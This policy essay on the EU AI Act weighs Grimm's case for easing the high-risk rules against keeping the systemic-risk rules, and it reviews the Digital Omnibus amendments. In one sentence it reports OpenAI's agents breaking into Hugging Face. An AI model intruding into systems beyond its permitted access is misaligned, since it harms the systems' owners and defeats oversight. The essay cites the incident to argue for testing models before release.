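These claims are largely independent. The high-risk rules could be too broad even if Grimm had misread the law on quizzes, and the systemic-risk rules could be worth keeping even if the high-risk rules were also worth keeping.

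### Is the quiz tool high-risk?

Grimm says he isn't a lawyer and has low confidence in his legal reading, but most of it holds up. The teacher doesn't sell the tool, but the Act also covers systems that people build and put into service for their own use. The exemption for personal use doesn't apply, because the teacher uses the tool at work.

It is less clear whether the tool is an AI system. A reader commented below the essay that AI had apparently helped write Grimm's version, but that the finished tool might not use any. The Act covers systems that infer how to produce their outputs, and recital 12 excludes those that only follow rules set by people. If the tool gives one worksheet to everyone who scores below 60% and another to everyone else, the Act probably doesn't cover it, even if a chatbot wrote the code. The Act probably does apply if the tool sends each pupil's answers to a language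 model that writes new exercises.

Article 6(3) provides another possible exemption, which Grimm's legal footnote doesn't discuss. A system on the Annex III list is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only does a narrow preparatory task. But this exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people, according to Management Solutions' *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. A tool that records each pupil's weaknesses and sets homework to match probably profiles them. Having the teacher check the homework wouldn't help, because human involvement doesn't take a system out of the high-risk class, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard.

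The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, contain examples of systems that should and should not count as high-risk. Secure Privacy (2026), a compliance company, reports that the consultation ran until 23 July and that the Commission promised a final version by the end of the year. The guidelines won't bind the courts, but a clear example about homework tools would remove much of the teacher's uncertainty.

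Grimm is therefore probably right about the classification, at least for a tool that uses AI to assess individual pupils. The duties are somewhat lighter than his list suggests. If the teacher does no model training himself, the data rules cover only the data he uses for testing. He can assess his own compliance, because biometric systems are currently the only Annex III systems that may need an outside assessor. For the fundamental-rights assessment, the AI Office must provide a questionnaire, and the school can reuse parts of its data-protection assessment.

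However, the teacher would still need technical documentation, event logs and a quality management system. The European Union's amending regulation lets small companies meet some of these requirements in a simplified form, but a public school probably doesn't legally count as a small company. The teacher may therefore get less relief than a small company would, despite having less time for paperwork.

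In another of Grimm's examples, an electrician builds a tool that assigns staff to jobs according to their availability and skills. Annex III covers tools that allocate tasks based on behaviour or personal traits. Skills might count as a trait, but a tool that only checked calendars would not be covered. Grimm also describes a small water utility with a tool that adjusts its valves to prevent burst pipes. The Act covers this tool more clearly, because recital 55 gives water pressure monitoring as an example of a safety component. A tool that only forecast demand to save energy would probably not be covered, since the amended definition excludes features that only improve efficiency.

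### Can a list of uses keep up?

The comparison with electricity is weaker than the quiz example because Annex III doesn't depend on predicting every use of AI. It lists particular uses within eight sensitive areas, and the high-risk duties don't apply to a new use that isn't on the list. Similarly, somebody in 1882 could have seen that hospital wiring would need special care without foreseeing television.

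The Commission can also add uses to the list or remove them by delegated act. It can remove a use only if that use no longer poses a significant risk and removing it doesn't lower the overall level of protection. Silicon Continent is therefore too optimistic when it says that this power would let the Commission suspend large parts of the law.

A more serious problem is that the categories have no minimum size. The wording about learning outcomes covers both a weekend project for 30 pupils and a commercial product for 3 million. As software becomes cheaper to build, weekend projects will multiply much faster than national exam systems.

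Lawmakers could fix this and keep the list by exempting tools that people build for their own class or small team, provided that nobody's grades, school place or job depends on the result. This condition is needed because even a small tool can seriously harm someone, for instance if a pupil has to repeat a year because of its output.

### What compliance costs

Grimm reports that complying with the GDPR cost between $1.7 million for small and medium-sized firms and $70 million for large companies. He has no figures for the AI Act itself but considers similar costs plausible.

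The lower figure can't be typical even for the GDPR. Most small and medium-sized firms in the EU are at the small end. The EU defines a micro-enterprise as a firm with fewer than 10 staff and no more than €2 million in turnover or assets, and few such firms could spend $1.7 million. The GDPR also covers almost everything a company does with personal data, while the high-risk duties apply to particular systems, which many companies won't have.

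Grimm adds that American investment in European ventures fell after the GDPR, while investment in American ventures did not. That suggests the GDPR deterred investors, but a different law could have a much larger or smaller effect.

His argument works better without these figures. If the paperwork for the quiz tool took 40 hours, 120 times as long as Grimm took to build it, the teacher would probably give up. A company that spent €200,000 on compliance and sold its product to 5,000 schools would need only €40 from each to recover the money. A compliance burden that doesn't depend on the number of users falls hardest on small projects, and the gap widens as AI makes building faster.

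The fines threaten small firms less than Grimm's mention of multi-million-euro penalties suggests. For breaches of the high-risk duties, the maximum for small and medium-sized firms is 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is lower, so a firm with a turnover of €1 million could pay at most €30,000. Grimm also concedes that authorities will seldom punish small users, although he worries that they will choose their targets for political reasons.

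*“Simplifying” European AI Regulation* (Hacker, Kilian and Costas, 2025) offers direct evidence on the AI Act from 15 interviews with companies and civil-society groups in September and October 2025 and a follow-up workshop with 15 participants. Some companies said they limited or avoided high-risk AI even when this meant losing business. Others described longer development times, reluctant customers and nervous investors. The forklift maker Jungheinrich complained about having to produce "20 or 50 required documents" and keep them up to date.

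These accounts support Grimm's claim that the rules discourage some uses. But the interviewees were broadly positive about the Act, and Hacker and colleagues concluded that the main obstacle was the overlap between EU laws rather than the Act itself. The bank N26, for instance, estimated that the Act's conformity assessment overlaps by about 90% with German rules on risk management in banks. The sample is small, the companies have an interest in stressing their costs, and none had yet had to comply with the high-risk rules. The interviews therefore show how the rules could slow adoption but not by how much.

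The amending regulation acknowledges a compliance burden "heavier than expected" and attributes it to late technical standards and member states that were slow to set up their authorities. If that is right, some of the burden is temporary and a delay will reduce it. People covered by the rules would still have to fill in the forms, but they would have better instructions.

### How narrow the systemic-risk rules are

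According to a commentary in Fortune (2025), about 10 companies fall under the safety and security rules, and they can easily afford the requirements. That count is close to the 12 developers on Epoch AI's list. But the number will grow if the Commission keeps the 10^25 FLOP threshold, so Grimm's claim that the rules reach only the most powerful models depends partly on whether the Commission raises it.

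Compliance also takes up a larger share of a model's budget when the model is just above the threshold. If compliance cost $3 million per model, that would be over 40% of the roughly $7 million in computing needed to reach 10^25 FLOP, but only about 4% of the computing cost at 10^26. An expense of that size might matter to a smaller developer such as Mistral, though it would hardly affect OpenAI.

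Grimm's defence covers only these stricter duties. Someone who accepts his argument about catastrophic risks could still want to simplify the lighter duties on documentation and copyright that apply to most general-purpose models.

### What the Omnibus changed

The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI in November 2025. Parliament and the Council reached a deal on 7 May 2026 and adopted it in June, only weeks before the high-risk rules were due to apply. These are the changes that bear most on Grimm's argument:

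| Part of the Act | Before | After the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for uses in Annex III, such as hiring and education | From 2 August 2026 | From 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for AI in regulated products | From 2 August 2027 | From 2 August 2028 |
| High-risk AI in machinery | Directly under the Act's high-risk rules | Under machinery law, with matching AI requirements to apply by 2 August 2028 |
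| Listed systems that a provider considers not high-risk | The provider documents its reasons and registers the system | The same, with less information in the register |
| Simplified quality management | Micro-enterprises only | All small and medium-sized firms |
| List of uses in Annex III | Eight areas | No change |
| Duties for general-purpose models | From 2 August 2025, enforceable a year later | No change to the dates |

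The outcome matches Grimm's argument in one respect, because lawmakers postponed the high-risk duties but not those for general-purpose models.

Grimm asked for rules to be eased and removed, but for Annex III, the Omnibus mostly delays them. His teacher builds the quiz tool in early 2028, a few months after the new start date, and would have to comply. If the teacher decided that the tool qualified for the Article 6(3) exception, he would have to write down his reasons and register the tool. Grimm welcomed the Commission's proposal to drop this registration duty, while EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, considered it one of the Commission's worst proposals. Parliament and the Council kept the duty in a lighter form.

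The amendments for regulated products are closer to what Grimm wanted. Lawmakers moved machinery and narrowed the definition of a safety component. By August 2027, the Commission must also identify where it can limit the Act's requirements because another product law already provides equal protection.

For some listed uses, a delay could become a permanent exemption. A system on the market before the new date has to comply only if its design later changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. In *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, Soares (2026) quotes Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the original Act, as saying that a hiring system launched before December 2027 may stay outside the law indefinitely.

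Under the final text, the seller can keep selling the unchanged design to new customers. A company that launches a CV sorter on 1 December 2027 could therefore avoid duties that a rival launching on 3 December must meet. The exemption may not last long, since companies often replace the model inside such a product, but the Act doesn't say whether that counts as a significant change of design. This is a poor way to narrow the rules, because it favours large products already on the market over small tools built later.

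### Suspending, deleting or repealing

Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, wanted to go further than a fixed delay. In a September 2025 speech quoted by Silicon Continent, he called for suspending the high-risk phase until the EU better understood its drawbacks. He also said the EU should judge models after the fact, by their "real-world capabilities and demonstrated risks".

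His first proposal is close to Grimm's view, but his second is hard to reconcile with the systemic-risk rules. Waiting for demonstrated risks makes sense when a mistake is small and easy to correct, like homework that is too hard. It makes much less sense for a model that might help someone build a biological weapon, which is why the Act requires tests before release. The case for experimenting with uses while taking precautions with models depends on this difference. It supports Grimm's position on quizzes better than his position on large hiring systems, which could wrongly reject thousands of people before anyone noticed.

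Meta (2025) would keep the opposite part of the Act. Its submission in the German parliament's lobby register, dated 14 October 2025, asked the EU to delete the whole chapter on general-purpose models and regulate only uses. Meta also wanted a pause in the high-risk rules and a narrower list of high-risk uses that would leave out, for example, translation tools and scheduling assistants.

Meta argues that the most immediate risks come from how people use AI, and that data protection, consumer and product safety laws already deal with many of them. It also objects that the model rules demand standardised tests that don't yet exist. It estimates that compliance takes millions of euros per model release and tens of full-time staff, but gives no breakdown. It says legislators added these rules without any numerical analysis of their cost.

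The complaint about missing standards is fair, since experts still disagree about how to test for several of the named risks. The proposal to regulate only uses is much weaker, because the list of high-risk uses does little about lone attackers, and the company that made the model is often the only one a regulator can usefully ask to take precautions. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face nine months after Meta wrote that the concerns behind the model rules had "not materialised".

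Regulating only uses would also move work from model makers to their customers. Hacker and colleagues report that small firms building high-risk systems already struggle to get the information they need from the makers of general-purpose models. The amended Article 25 requires suppliers of models for such systems to agree in writing on the information and access they will provide. Deleting the chapter on models would remove model makers' separate duty to provide documentation to the firms that build on their models.

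In *The Strange Kafka World of the EU AI Act*, Garicano argues for repealing the Act entirely. Gabriele Mazzini, who drafted the original proposal, has come close to this view. He told a Zurich newspaper that lawmakers should undo the Act or change it substantially, and that closing specific gaps in existing law would have been better. That approach might work for hiring, where discrimination law already exists. It is harder to see which existing law would have required a company to test, before release, a model's ability to break into computer networks.

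### Moving duties into sector laws

Hacker and colleagues would reorganise the high-risk rules instead of suspending them. They suggest a separate directive on AI at work, partly because the treaty article on which the AI Act is based excludes provisions on employees' rights. The current rules would stay in force until the directive was ready. The rules for credit scoring and insurance could move to financial law, which already requires banks and insurers to manage similar risks.

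For products such as medical devices, sector authorities would add the necessary AI rules to their own laws by a fixed date, for example 2 August 2028. Any sector that missed the deadline would come back under the AI Act. Without this safeguard, an industry could escape the Act and then spend years delaying the sector rules meant to replace it.

Sector laws can sometimes regulate AI better than the AI Act, for example in medicine. The Act requires an appropriate level of "accuracy", but accuracy can be a misleading measure of a medical test. If 1% of patients have a disease, a program that declares everyone healthy is 99% accurate but misses every patient who has the disease. EU law on medical devices instead requires clinical evidence that a device's benefits outweigh its risks.

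The Finnish industry association Teknologiateollisuus also wants a single assessment for AI in products, as in aviation and the car industry. It says companies are dropping promising innovations because the current system is too complex, but the association represents those companies.

Michael McNamara, Parliament's lead negotiator on the Omnibus, acknowledged to Soares that overlapping rules can be hard for companies. But he warned that moving AI into sector laws could delay common standards and amount to deregulation. Caroli gave the example of a doll whose chatbot tells a child to do something harmful. She said nobody could hold the manufacturer accountable until toy-safety law had its own AI rules.

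The machinery amendment will test both views. The Commission must add requirements to machinery law that give a level of protection consistent with the AI Act's. EDRi's *AI Omnibus deal* (2026) objects that machinery law deals with physical safety, while AI in a factory can also set the pace of work and monitor staff. Annex III would still cover a separate program that ranks workers by speed. It is less clear whether it would cover a machine's built-in safety system that also collects data on the operator.

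### Harms that a model test cannot show

EDRi wanted Parliament and the Council to reject the Omnibus and leave the Act as it was. It argues that AI is already in use in workplaces, schools, policing and migration control, and that every month of delay leaves people there without the promised protection. EDRi doesn't measure how many people these systems have harmed, but it says the Commission didn't do a proper impact assessment of the delay either.

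A serious objection to Grimm's position is that even excellent tests of a model would miss some harms, because whether a system's risks materialise often depends on how people deploy it (Verfassungsblog, 2024).

Suppose Dommel, the invented company, tests its model Merel on thousands of identical CVs under men's and women's names, and Merel rates them equally. A recruiter then tells Merel to reject anyone with a career gap. Among the applicants, 50 of the 500 men and 150 of the 500 women have such a gap, many of the women because they took time off to raise children. Merel follows the instruction and rejects three times as many women as men. Dommel could not have found this in its tests, because the problem comes from the recruiter's rule.

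Discrimination law already applies to the recruiter, as Grimm could point out, but each woman sees only her own rejection. To prove discrimination, she or an equality body would need records of how the system treated the other applicants. The high-risk rules require such records, along with human oversight and information for the people affected. Without these rules, existing law would be harder to use, and the national governments that Grimm wants to intervene would have less evidence of a problem.

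A better reply is that this justifies duties for recruiters, police forces and benefits offices, but not for a teacher who sets homework. Lawmakers could keep the duties for systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a school place, and exempt small tools that decide nothing important. That would answer most of Grimm's complaint about the quiz, though it would not satisfy his wider wish for governments to observe AI in use before regulating it. The CV example shows why waiting is risky when the harm is hard to see.

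### Whether frustration with one part endangers the other

Grimm's political claim has some support. Garicano's case for repeal discusses a start-up's trouble with an AI tutor alongside the treatment of an already released model as a systemic risk, so a reader annoyed by one may turn against both. The Fortune commentary also criticises people who attack rules for the largest AI companies in the name of helping start-ups.

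The Omnibus is the best evidence so far, but it is ambiguous. Lawmakers reopened the Act under heavy pressure from business and still kept the dates for general-purpose models unchanged. That suggests they can distinguish these rules from the rest of the Act. But Grimm could also say that delaying other parts of the Act relieved enough frustration to protect the rest.

EDRi fears that reopening a law before it fully applies teaches companies to treat implementation as another chance to weaken it. Some civil-society groups interviewed by Hacker and colleagues also worried that longer deadlines could lead to a wider revision. On this view, campaigners who help loosen the high-risk rules make it easier for Meta to ask next time for the model rules to be deleted.

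Grimm advises groups that defend the systemic-risk rules to support easing the others, because this would make them more credible to people who care mainly about growth. They could also lose allies such as EDRi, who defend the Act as a whole. That would be less likely if they campaigned for a specific exemption for small tools than if they called for whole categories to be removed. The groups have until December 2027 to obtain an exemption before the rules apply to teachers like the one Grimm describes. If the technical standards are late again, companies will probably ask for another delay before then.
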